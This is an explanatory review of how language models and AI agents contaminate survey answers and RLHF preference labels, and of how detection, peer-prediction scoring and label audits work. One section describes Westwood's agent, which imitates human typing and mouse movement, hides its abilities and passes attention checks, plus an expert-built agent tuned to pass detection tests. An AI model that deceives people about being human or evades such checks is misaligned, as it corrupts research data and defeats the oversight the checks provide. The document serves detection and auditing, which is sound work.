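These experiments date from the early days of ChatGPT, and later estimates vary widely with the method. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked language models whether written answers from seven surveys were AI-generated. Their best detector, GPT-3.5-Turbo, flagged 6% of answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 31% of answers from 2023 and 2024. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 6%, at least a quarter of the later answers were AI-generated. But the surveys covered different topics,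 and the detector wrongly flagged 14% of the answers to one of the older surveys. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrongly flagged over 40% of the older answers on average.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei also generated model answers to the same questions and looked for submitted answers that closely matched them. With a strict cut-off, this flagged only about 2% of the later answers. The method probably misses most people who use a model, because they may edit the text or get a differently worded answer.

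Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use a model to help with their answers from AI agents that complete a survey on their own. They argue that such agents are much harder to deploy within a survey platform, because platforms check identities and track behaviour over time. One of the writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the question. The distinction still matters for auditing, because a person who asks a chatbot and then clicks on its choice has a real identity and moves the mouse like a human.

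### AI systems that pass attention checks

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to take surveys. One part of the agent reads each page, including images and video, and enters the answers. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, with a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the model receives an invented person's age, education, income and other details, and a record of its earlier answers. The agent imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types one key at a time with occasional mistakes and corrections.

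Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. The checks included instructions to follow, reading questions, a reasoning problem and promises to pay attention. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials (99.8% correct) and answered 18 of the 20 checks correctly every time. When told that humans should type 17 and language models should type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It declined 97.7% of requests that would have revealed unusual abilities, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

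Westwood's test is strong evidence that passing an attention check no longer shows that a person read the question. It doesn't show how many AI agents take surveys, or whether one could keep a platform account for months. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the code, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on several agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, to find tests that agents still fail. Five of the tests flagged agents often and people rarely. The best were based on signs in typing, such as unusually fast or evenly timed keystrokes, too few key presses, or suspicious pasting. Another used an instruction in transparent text that software could read but people couldn't see.

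| Source of answers | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Some failures on platforms may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who use a model for only part of their answers. The percentages are therefore rough estimates of automation and don't measure all model use.

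A Prolific-funded study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found a lower rate, flagging fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could check the detection tool. Still, both studies found by far the highest rate on Mechanical Turk, so a company can reduce the problem considerably by choosing where it recruits.

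The five tests caught every agent that ran on its own without advance knowledge of them, including agents with an improved version of Westwood's prompt. They missed about a third of the surveys that ChatGPT Atlas, an AI browser, completed with human help. An expert who knew the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that passed the four tests it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues consider such an agent too slow and expensive to be profitable. However, it might be profitable in expert rating work, which can pay far more than $1 a task, and running costs may fall.

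### What a click hides

Typed text contains many clues to model use that a choice between A and B doesn't. In the Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model resembled one another more than human summaries did. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) received answers with phrases that suggested a model had written them, such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". They also logged copying or pasting by 45% of participants in a pilot study, although people can copy text for innocent reasons.

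In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about the use of language models in written answers. Of the 100 who had collected such answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model use. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. More experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed model use, which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

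When a rater only clicks A or B, there is no writing style or typing to examine, so the most effective test from the platform study can't be used. Hidden instructions may still catch an agent that reads the page's code or a rater who copies the whole page into a chatbot, but they won't catch someone who photographs the screen with a phone.

A company could recover some of this evidence by asking raters for a short written reason on some items. But a rater can let a model choose the answer and then write the reason by hand. A reason that looks model-written also doesn't prove that a model made the choice, since a rater may compare the answers carefully and use a model only to improve their English.

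### Subtracting the model's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a method that analyzes the raters' choices themselves and treats using a language model as a known shortcut. The company has a language model label the same items, then looks for agreement between raters that the model's labels don't explain.

First, the company sorts the items by the model's label, so that all items where the model chose A are in one group and all items where it chose B are in another. Within a group, the method adds a point if the rater and a randomly chosen peer agree on the same item. It then subtracts a point if the rater's answer to that item agrees with the peer's answer to a randomly chosen item from the group. The final score is

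score = Σ_k P(Z = k) × (agreement on the same item − agreement on random items, both with Z = k)

Here Z is the model's label and P(Z = k) is the share of items on which the model chose k. For scales with more than two answers, the method first learns from the data which combinations of answers count as agreement.

For example, suppose careful raters choose A on 75% of the items where the model chose A, and two careful raters agree on the same item 70% of the time. If their answers came from different items picked at random from this group, they would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so their score is 0.70 − 0.625 = 0.075. A rater who copies the model always answers A in this group and agrees with a careful rater on the same item 75% of the time, which is more often than two careful raters agree with each other. But the copier would also agree with a careful rater 75% of the time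 on different items, so the copier's score is 0.

In practice, the rater's chatbot may give different answers from the company's, even if both use the same model. The method then depends on how much the company's labels explain. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove two results:

| Assumption | What the method can handle |
|---|---|
| Once the company's model labels are known, a cheater's model label says almost nothing more about the right answer or about other cheaters' labels | Any way of cheating, up to a small error |
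| Once the company's model labels are known, two careful people's labels are more closely related than a model's and a person's, or two models' | Raters who judge some items honestly and guess or copy on the rest |

The researchers checked these assumptions with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The first assumption generally failed, because two sets of labels from the same model stayed related even after accounting for a third set. The second generally held when the company used the same model as the cheaters. The method therefore has no firm guarantee against a rater who reads both answers and asks a model only when the choice looks close, since that rater decides whether to copy after forming an opinion.

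### How well it finds simulated cheaters

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One had 3,459 social media comments, each judged by five crowd workers for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The other had 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. Nobody knew which of the original raters had been careless, so the researchers treated all of them as careful and replaced some with simulated cheaters. One kind copied GPT-4, another answered at random, and a third gave the dataset's most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the raters.

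The results below give the probability that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing would give 0.5. The middle column gives the 10th percentile, which shows how badly each method did with unfavourable mixtures of cheaters.

| Method | Preferences, average | Preferences, 10th percentile | Toxicity, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
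| Dawid and Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Peer prediction without model labels | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Counting only agreement that differs from GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Peer prediction with model labels | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The new method did much better than the older ones on preferences but only slightly better on toxicity. With some mixtures of cheaters, the older methods scored below 0.5 on preferences, meaning they ranked cheaters above the original raters more often than not. The older methods worked well when few raters copied a model, or when each cheater copied a different one, because the cheaters then stood out from the other raters.

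Even an AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify accusing individual raters. If the scores of cheaters and honest raters follow bell curves of equal width, and the company accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, it will catch about 43% of the cheaters. With 10 cheaters among 100 raters, it would flag about four cheaters and four or five honest raters.

Labelling half of the items with a model was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in nearly all of the tests. If the company doesn't know which model raters use, the researchers suggest calculating the score with several candidate models and keeping the lowest. That makes it harder for a copier to escape detection, but each extra model also gives a careful rater another chance of a low score.

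The simulated cheaters were simpler than many real ones, and all five models are now old. Newer models may reproduce more of what careful raters share, which would leave less human agreement for the method to measure. The researchers warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement between people could consist of shared mistakes.

A careful rater who happens to agree with the model on every item would score zero, as would a rater who copied the model. A rater with unusual taste can also score low, while raters who share a different shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, can get high scores. A company could reduce the effect of that shortcut by grouping items by both the model's choice and which side has the longer answer. This creates four groups instead of two, so each rater needs more shared items for a reliable score.

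## Reports from real data collection

Researchers have tested most of these checks in experiments, but it is harder to find out which ones companies use on raters of commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic described their methods in some detail in papers from 2020 to 2022. Since then, much of the public information has come from journalists, raters and outsiders who audit published data.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their early raters

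For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened them. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with the researchers' own marking and ranking at least 75% of the time, but treated this as a soft cut-off and made the final choice by judgement.

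This screening measures how well people judge outputs when they want the job, not whether they still read every output months later. It also favours candidates who share the researchers' taste. A lapse during the real work could create many bad labels at once. Each rater ranked four to nine outputs at a time and the researchers split every ranking into pairs, so one careless ranking of nine outputs produces 36 preference labels.

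According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic judged its raters by their writing. Raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific raters, who had supplied about 80% of the data, and picked those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also banned a few people for very poor work.

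A good conversation is some evidence that the rater read the chosen reply, because the rater had to respond to it, but it doesn't show whether they read the rejected one. A rater could read only the first reply, choose it and write a thoughtful follow-up.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters, which the researchers called poor, comes from a later comparison on 320 items, so its margin of error is about five points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, reports an equivalent figure of 73%. But OpenAI left out comparisons where either person had no preference, and two summaries of one text are probably easier to compare than two replies in an open conversation. The ten-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's raters were less careful. OpenAI also found that excluding the raters who agreed least with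 its researchers did not help.

Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A rater could have read both answers in full without noticing that the links were broken, so whether a rater "checked" an output depends partly on what the company asked for.

### What developers disclose now

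*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about how they build and release their models. Twelve of the questions cover how a developer acquires data. Three of those are about where new data made by people comes from, what instructions the workers get, and what their pay, location and protections are. None of the 12 covers whether anyone checks the work, so a developer could answer them all in full without revealing whether it had ever used a gold item.

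Anthropic scored zero on all three questions about human-made data in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the index's entry on the company. Anthropic confirms there that it uses internal teams and outside vendors, but it treats further details as proprietary. The scorers gave no credit for the instructions in Anthropic's older papers because it is unclear whether the company still uses them. It is also unclear whether the company still uses the writing checks from 2022.

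In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic commits to working only with platforms that offer fair pay and safe workplaces. ConductAtlas reproduces an almost identical passage from the newer card for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither passage covers how anyone checks the labels. Anthropic summarises the training method for Claude Sonnet 5.5, its latest mid-range model, in two sentences that mention "substantial post-training" but not raters.

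These passages contain nothing about gold items, repeated items or telemetry, but Anthropic may still use such checks. A company has a good reason to keep the details from its raters. The suppliers may also do the checking. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) describes large technology companies as subcontracting data work through long chains of suppliers and online platforms. A developer at the end of such a chain may receive the labels without the logs that an auditor would need.

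### Time limits for Google's raters

Several reports describe the working conditions of people who rate Google's chatbots, many of whom work for the contractor GlobalLogic. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate from a person who works with GlobalLogic's raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article.

Most of the evidence about time limits is testimony. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces parts of a Guardian investigation for which ten of Google's AI trainers gave interviews and complained of tighter and tighter deadlines. One rater, who worked on several versions of Gemini, said her limit had dropped from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more.

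Bloomberg had earlier reported time limits as short as three minutes for some tasks on Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Its reporters spoke to workers and obtained internal training documents, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one document, Google warned raters that Bard's answers might misrepresent their sources or add information not found in them. To find such errors, a rater has to compare the answer closely with its sources, which is hard to do in three minutes.

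In its guidelines, Google used to tell Gemini raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths, according to Android Authority, which cites a TechCrunch article. Such a rule keeps out some labels from careful raters who don't know the subject. An auditor could mistake those labels for the work of careless raters.

Google told the Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that the raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements, not a reward model. They could still affect the models indirectly, for example if Google used the measurements to decide which version to release. The reports are good evidence that some raters had too little time, but they don't establish that Google trained Gemini on the resulting ratings.

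GlobalLogic's US raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to the Guardian's sources. Hourly pay normally removes the reward for rushing, but raters on a short timer are still under pressure to hurry. Workers on online platforms mostly train themselves in their own time, Casilli says in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The article also cites a 2022 study that found platform workers in poorer countries were unpaid for about a third of their working hours. Workers have a reason to rush unpaid training, which makes them more likely to misread instructions.

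### How a short timer produces suspicious labels

Suppose a task contains two 500-word answers. Reading both at 250 words a minute takes four minutes. That leaves the rater 26 minutes to check facts and decide under a 30-minute limit, but only 11 under a 15-minute limit, so halving the limit removes more than half of the remaining time. If looking up a fact takes three minutes, the rater can check up to eight facts under the longer limit and three under the shorter one. With a three-minute limit, the rater couldn't finish reading.

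Suppose 3% of tasks need more than 30 minutes of careful work and a third need more than 15. If a rater works carefully whenever there is enough time and guesses on the rest, the new 15-minute timer lowers the commitment rate η from 97% to 67%, even though the rater is just as willing to do the work.

With δ at 0.2, this rater's match rate on repeated items would fall from about 89% to 77%. An auditor who expects a 90% match rate and uses 117 repeats would almost certainly flag the rater. A rater who chose the longer answer when time ran short would pass the repeats but miss gold items where the longer answer contains a false statement. A rater short of time could also paste both answers into a chatbot.

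If the time limit is causing the failures, they should begin when the limit changes, affect many raters at once, and be concentrated on long items or ones with many facts to check. Working times should also cluster just below the limit. To test one rater, an auditor could give them some of the failed items again without a timer. The rushed labels are unreliable whether the rater or the limit caused the failures, but replacing the rater won't improve them if the next person gets the same 15 minutes.

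### An audit of Anthropic's published data

People outside a data collection project usually have only the finished labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched part of Anthropic's public preference data for labels that favored a response for its length or flattery. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more, so researchers don't have to retrain the model thousands of times, leaving out one label each time.

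The auditor first trains a reward model on all the labels and collects a small set of trusted ones. For length, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. Each training label then gets the score

influence = −(∇L)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ shows how the penalty for this one label changes as the reward model's parameters change. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the data constrain those parameters. Together they give the direction in which the label moves the parameters. The first factor, ∇L, shows whether moving them in that direction raises the total penalty on the trusted labels. A high positive score means the label makes the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

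For example, suppose someone asks whether Luxembourg is in the EU. One answer confirms it in one sentence, and the other also lists treaties and organisations. A label favouring the second answer pushes the reward model towards long answers, so the label would tend to get a high score.

To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 pairs and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that they favoured the longer answer. A reversed label scored higher than an unaltered one 80% of the time. However, an auditor catching 80% of the reversed labels would also flag about 34% of the unaltered ones, so only about one in seven flagged labels would be reversed. Some of the unaltered labels may have been wrong from the start.

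The researchers then took the 100 original labels with the highest scores and 100 chosen at random. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, picked the more helpful answer in each pair or called a tie, without seeing the original label. The researchers counted a label as wrong if it contradicted this new judgement. They did the same for flattery, using a different trusted set.

| Labels examined | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
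|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 highest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery, 100 highest scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery, 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method clearly finds questionable labels more often than chance. The random sample gives a better estimate of the dataset's error rate, 13%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The 47% rate is too high to apply to the whole dataset because the researchers picked those 100 labels as the most suspicious of 15,000. At a 13% error rate, about 1,950 pairs would be mislabelled, and the top 100 would contain only 47 of them.

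Even the random samples differ, at 13% and 33%, by too much to be due to chance. They came from different training sets, and the people judging them may also have applied different standards. Excluding ties, the new judgements matched 84% of the original labels in one random sample and 64% in the other. The lower figure is close to the 63% that Anthropic reported. Many of the "mislabelled" pairs may therefore reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

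The result also depends on which answers the auditor puts in the trusted set. When Min and colleagues replaced the short preferred answers in that set with long ones, the method ranked the reversed labels below the unaltered ones about 80% of the time. An auditor who trusts only short answers will therefore flag a careful rater who prefers detailed ones.

An auditor can't tell from a high score whether the rater was diligent without also knowing who gave the label. About 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's data when its researchers reviewed them, or roughly 4% each. That would be about 600 labels per person in a sample of 15,000, so a single rater who favoured long answers could have produced all 47 mislabelled pairs. With rater identities, an auditor could see whether the flagged labels come from a few people and then test those people with gold items.

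### Estimating the care of unpaid users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user knows what the question meant but doesn't have to read both answers. The company can't easily plant gold items or repeats, because users write their own prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with models of different strength. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ on average, the coin-flip model for paid raters also applies to users, with μ in place of p. The more often a user guesses, the closer they come to choosing the stronger model's answer 50% of the time.

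| How often careful people prefer the stronger model (μ) | Fully careful user | User who skips half | User who always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 74% | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the models are equally good, a user's choices don't show how careful the user was. Even when one model is stronger, a user who picks it 74% of the time could be fully careful or skip half the comparisons, depending on μ. Cai and Li therefore propose estimating μ separately by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs. That seems too few to measure η precisely. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 74%, the margin of error is about 12 points. If the estimate were 86%, a fully careful user would appear to skip a third of the comparisons.

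An error in μ matters less if the company only ranks users and drops those at the bottom, because the error changes everyone's estimate in the same direction. Ranking still takes many choices per user. With 50 choices each and μ at 74%, the best cut-off would misclassify about 8% of nearly perfect users and a similar share of users who guess on four fifths of the comparisons. A user who sees one comparison a week would need almost a year to make 50 choices.

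Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices, so all the simulated users had the same taste and differed only in how often they guessed. Real users also ask about different things. Someone who mostly asks easy questions may find the two models almost equally good. If the stronger model wins only 55% of this user's comparisons, the user will look like someone who guesses about 80% of the time. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by topic to reduce this problem.

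Shortcuts would be harder to detect. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look attentive. The company could compare the models only on answers of similar length, but that would leave fewer choices per user.

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also rely on unpaid votes, and Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that careless votes there were often indistinguishable from honest ones. Random votes shrink the gaps between models without changing their expected order. If 70% of careful voters prefer one model and a fifth of all votes are random, the model wins 66% of the time, and its lead on the Elo rating scale falls from about 147 points to 115. Votes that follow a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, can change the order because they favor models that write more. A site could use Cai and Li's method on regular visitors, but not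 on someone who votes only three times.

### Raters under strain

A rater may read every word and still judge differently after hours of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strained raters may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and are slower to offer practical advice. Checks on whether raters read the answers wouldn't detect this change.

The number of labels offers little protection if working conditions affect many raters in the same way. Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win. Its overall share then rises by three points, whether there are a thousand labels or a million. Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than it looks. If each rater gives one label, the number of independent labels that a group of n raters is worth is

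n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their labels. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The same reasoning applies to a time limit that a supplier imposes on everyone. But these values are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation directly among people who rate AI outputs.

The proposal has no data from raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. They plan a pilot study of three versions of Tülu 3, an openly available model, taken from successive stages of its training. Each version would answer 200 prompts, ranging from grief and loneliness to plain factual questions, and software would measure features such as how early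 an answer offers comfort. The pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable and can distinguish between types of prompt and stages of training. It would not test whether strain among raters caused any difference, because companies could also have made their models warmer on purpose.

A direct test needs records that developers and suppliers hold, such as what each rater had seen before each label. A company could also have raters judge the same pairs of answers twice, with a run of distressing prompts in between for some raters and neutral prompts for others. Ordinary indecision should produce reversals in both directions. If strain has the proposed effect, raters who saw the distressing prompts should switch towards the more comforting answer more often than raters who saw the neutral ones.

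## Training experiments: what unchecked labels do to a reward model

Low-effort raters who guess weaken the preferences that a reward model learns from careful raters, while raters who follow a shortcut can reverse them. Both results follow from the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Random labels shrink the reward margin

Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but raters take care on only 60% of items (η = 0.6) and flip a coin on the rest. The coin-flip model gives the share of labels for A:

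ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4/2 = 0.74

A reward model that fits these labels gives A a 74% chance of winning. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward margin for any share p:

reward margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

The margin would be 2.20 if every rater took care, but the coin flips reduce it to 1.05. A still gets the higher score. This holds whenever most careful raters prefer A and η is above zero, because coin flips pull the share towards one half but not past it.

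| Careful raters who prefer A | Labels for A at η = 0.6 | Margin with careful labels | Margin with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Unchecked labels shrink the reward margin most for the clearest preferences. Suppose 99% of careful raters reject a dangerous answer and 90% reject a merely unhelpful one. With careful labels, the margin against the dangerous answer is more than twice the margin against the unhelpful one. When some labels are coin flips, the margins are 1.35 and 1.05, so the two faults receive similar penalties.

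Smaller margins then weaken the last stage of training. With λ at 0.5, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the probability of A relative to B by 81, while a margin of 1.05 multiplies it by only 8. The developer could lower λ to give the scores more weight, but no single value of λ restores margins that have shrunk by different amounts. More labels don't restore them either, since they only make the estimate of 74% more precise. The developer also needs more labels to find out which answer people prefer, about 1/η² times as many for close pairs, or 2.8 times as many in this example.

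### Shortcut labels can reverse it

Now suppose the better answer is the shorter one, and 70% of careful raters prefer it. Raters again take care on 60% of items, but on the rest they pick the longer answer. Only careful raters ever choose the shorter answer, so its share of the labels is

ηp = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The reward margin changes from 0.85 in favour of the shorter answer to 0.32 in favour of the longer one. Collecting more labels increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order. The same is true of other errors that consistently push labels in one direction, such as the effect of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose.

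The order reverses when η falls below 1/(2p), so close preferences reverse first. If 90% of careful raters prefer the shorter answer, more than 44% of the labels must follow length to reverse the order. If 70% prefer it, 29% is enough, and if 55% prefer it, just over 9% is enough.

When the better answer is also the longer one, the shortcut exaggerates its lead, giving it 82% of the labels and a margin of 1.52. A reward model that sees both kinds of pair equally often can fit all these labels by giving an answer 0.60 points for being better and 0.92 points for being longer. With careful labels, it would have given 0.85 points for being better and none for being longer.

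Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use a more general formula, in which each item has its own probability ε that the label flips:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Coin flips correspond to ε = (1 − η)/2, which never exceeds one half. In the shortcut example, ε is 0.7 on pairs where the shorter answer is better, which reverses the preference because it is above one half. No value of ε fits the pairs where the longer answer is better, because the shortcut raises the longer answer's share from 70% to 82%. Xu and colleagues estimate ε partly from the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference in length. Their model can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when answers are long or unequal in length, but not that the errors favour the longer answer.

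### Swapping labels in Anthropic's data

To measure the effect of bad labels, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public data after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Wu tested both on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

Raters who guess are right half the time, so swapping 10% of the labels has the same effect as having raters guess on 20% of the items. In general, the careless share, 1 − η, is twice the swap rate. The table gives Wu's results for the smaller model.

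| Labels swapped | Equivalent careless share | Fall in accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

The average reward margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Raters would produce those swap rates by guessing on about 33% and 65% of the items.

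The derivation explains why accuracy hardly moved. A reward model counts as accurate on a pair if it scores the preferred answer higher, and random errors shrink the gap between the two scores without changing which is higher. A developer could easily miss the 0.9-point fall, because an accuracy figure from 8,552 pairs has a margin of error of about one point.

The figure for the larger model is less certain. If a reward model fitted its labels perfectly, its margins would halve at a swap rate of 25% or lower. Gemma's margins may have stayed larger than its labels justified, or Wu's curve may put the halfway point too high, since Wu tested no swap rates between 30% and 50%.

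These swaps came on top of errors already in the data. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. That looks low. If each pair had a right answer and both groups made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time. Swapping 16.3% of the labels would raise the error rate to about a third.

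A small change in accuracy can also hide many changed decisions. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked the two answers differently from the original model on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because nearly as many of these changes were from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of the changes would probably happen between any two training runs.

Comparing a model directly with one trained on the original labels reveals more than measuring its accuracy. A standard statistical test on the two models' answers detected the difference in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were swapped, and in all of them when 20% were. But a company that doubts its labels has no model trained on clean labels to compare with.

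### Close pairs and long answers

Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of the test pairs and nearly eliminated the average margin in both models. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins changed 23% of preferences and left the average margin largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do far more harm than errors on clear ones.

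This is the opposite of what the formula suggests. Reversing every label should mislead the reward model much more when careful raters split 95 to 5 than when they split 55 to 45, because it changes 95% to 5% rather than 55% to 45%. The earlier paper *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also conflicts with Wu's result. It reports that the fifth of pairs with the weakest preference strength made a reward model worse, and that swapping their labels made it better. Other researchers should repeat Wu's test before companies decide where to concentrate their checks. Guessing also changes fewer labels than Wu's swaps did, because a rater who guesses on the closest 30% of pairs leaves about half of those labels unchanged.

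As the swap rate rose to 30%, the smaller model's scores followed length more closely. The derivation doesn't predict this, because random errors don't favour long answers. Perhaps length is so easy to learn that a model still picks it up when noise hides subtler qualities. Wu describes the correlation as growing from 0.16 to 0.39, but these figures come from two different measures. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which peaked at 0.29 and then fell to 0.15. The 0.39 is a rank correlation at a 50% swap rate, where the labels contain no information, so the ordering by length must come from the model's starting state or from chance.

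### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Developers can use a reward model to choose the best of several outputs, so Wu also tested whether swapped labels made these choices worse. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from groups of one to 64. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that model also made the selections, choosing among many answers raised the score by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

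The reference scorer was trained on the same data, so it shares the original raters' mistakes and slightly favours longer answers. When it is also the picker, it scores its own choices, which makes the gain from clean labels look larger than an independent judge might find. The result at 50% is almost inevitable because those labels contain no information. The gradual decline at lower rates is more relevant to a real company.

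Wu also stresses that every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the groups grew, even when the reference scorer's scores did not rise. Random scoring would have the same effect, since the highest of 64 random numbers is on average higher than the highest of eight. A company therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to tell whether the model works.

### Why noise experiments disagree

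Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, they conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. When 30% of the labels were swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

The 79% figure is worse than it sounds because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave 55%, a loss of about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% would preserve more than four fifths of that advantage. Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased. Their results therefore agree with Wu's finding that the model becomes less confident but mostly ranks the answers in the same order.

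Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a language model with 770 million parameters directly on pairs of summaries or chatbot replies, without first training a reward model. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the trained model's outputs beat the starting model's. The same larger model had supplied the correct labels, so the clean data had no errors by the study's own standard.

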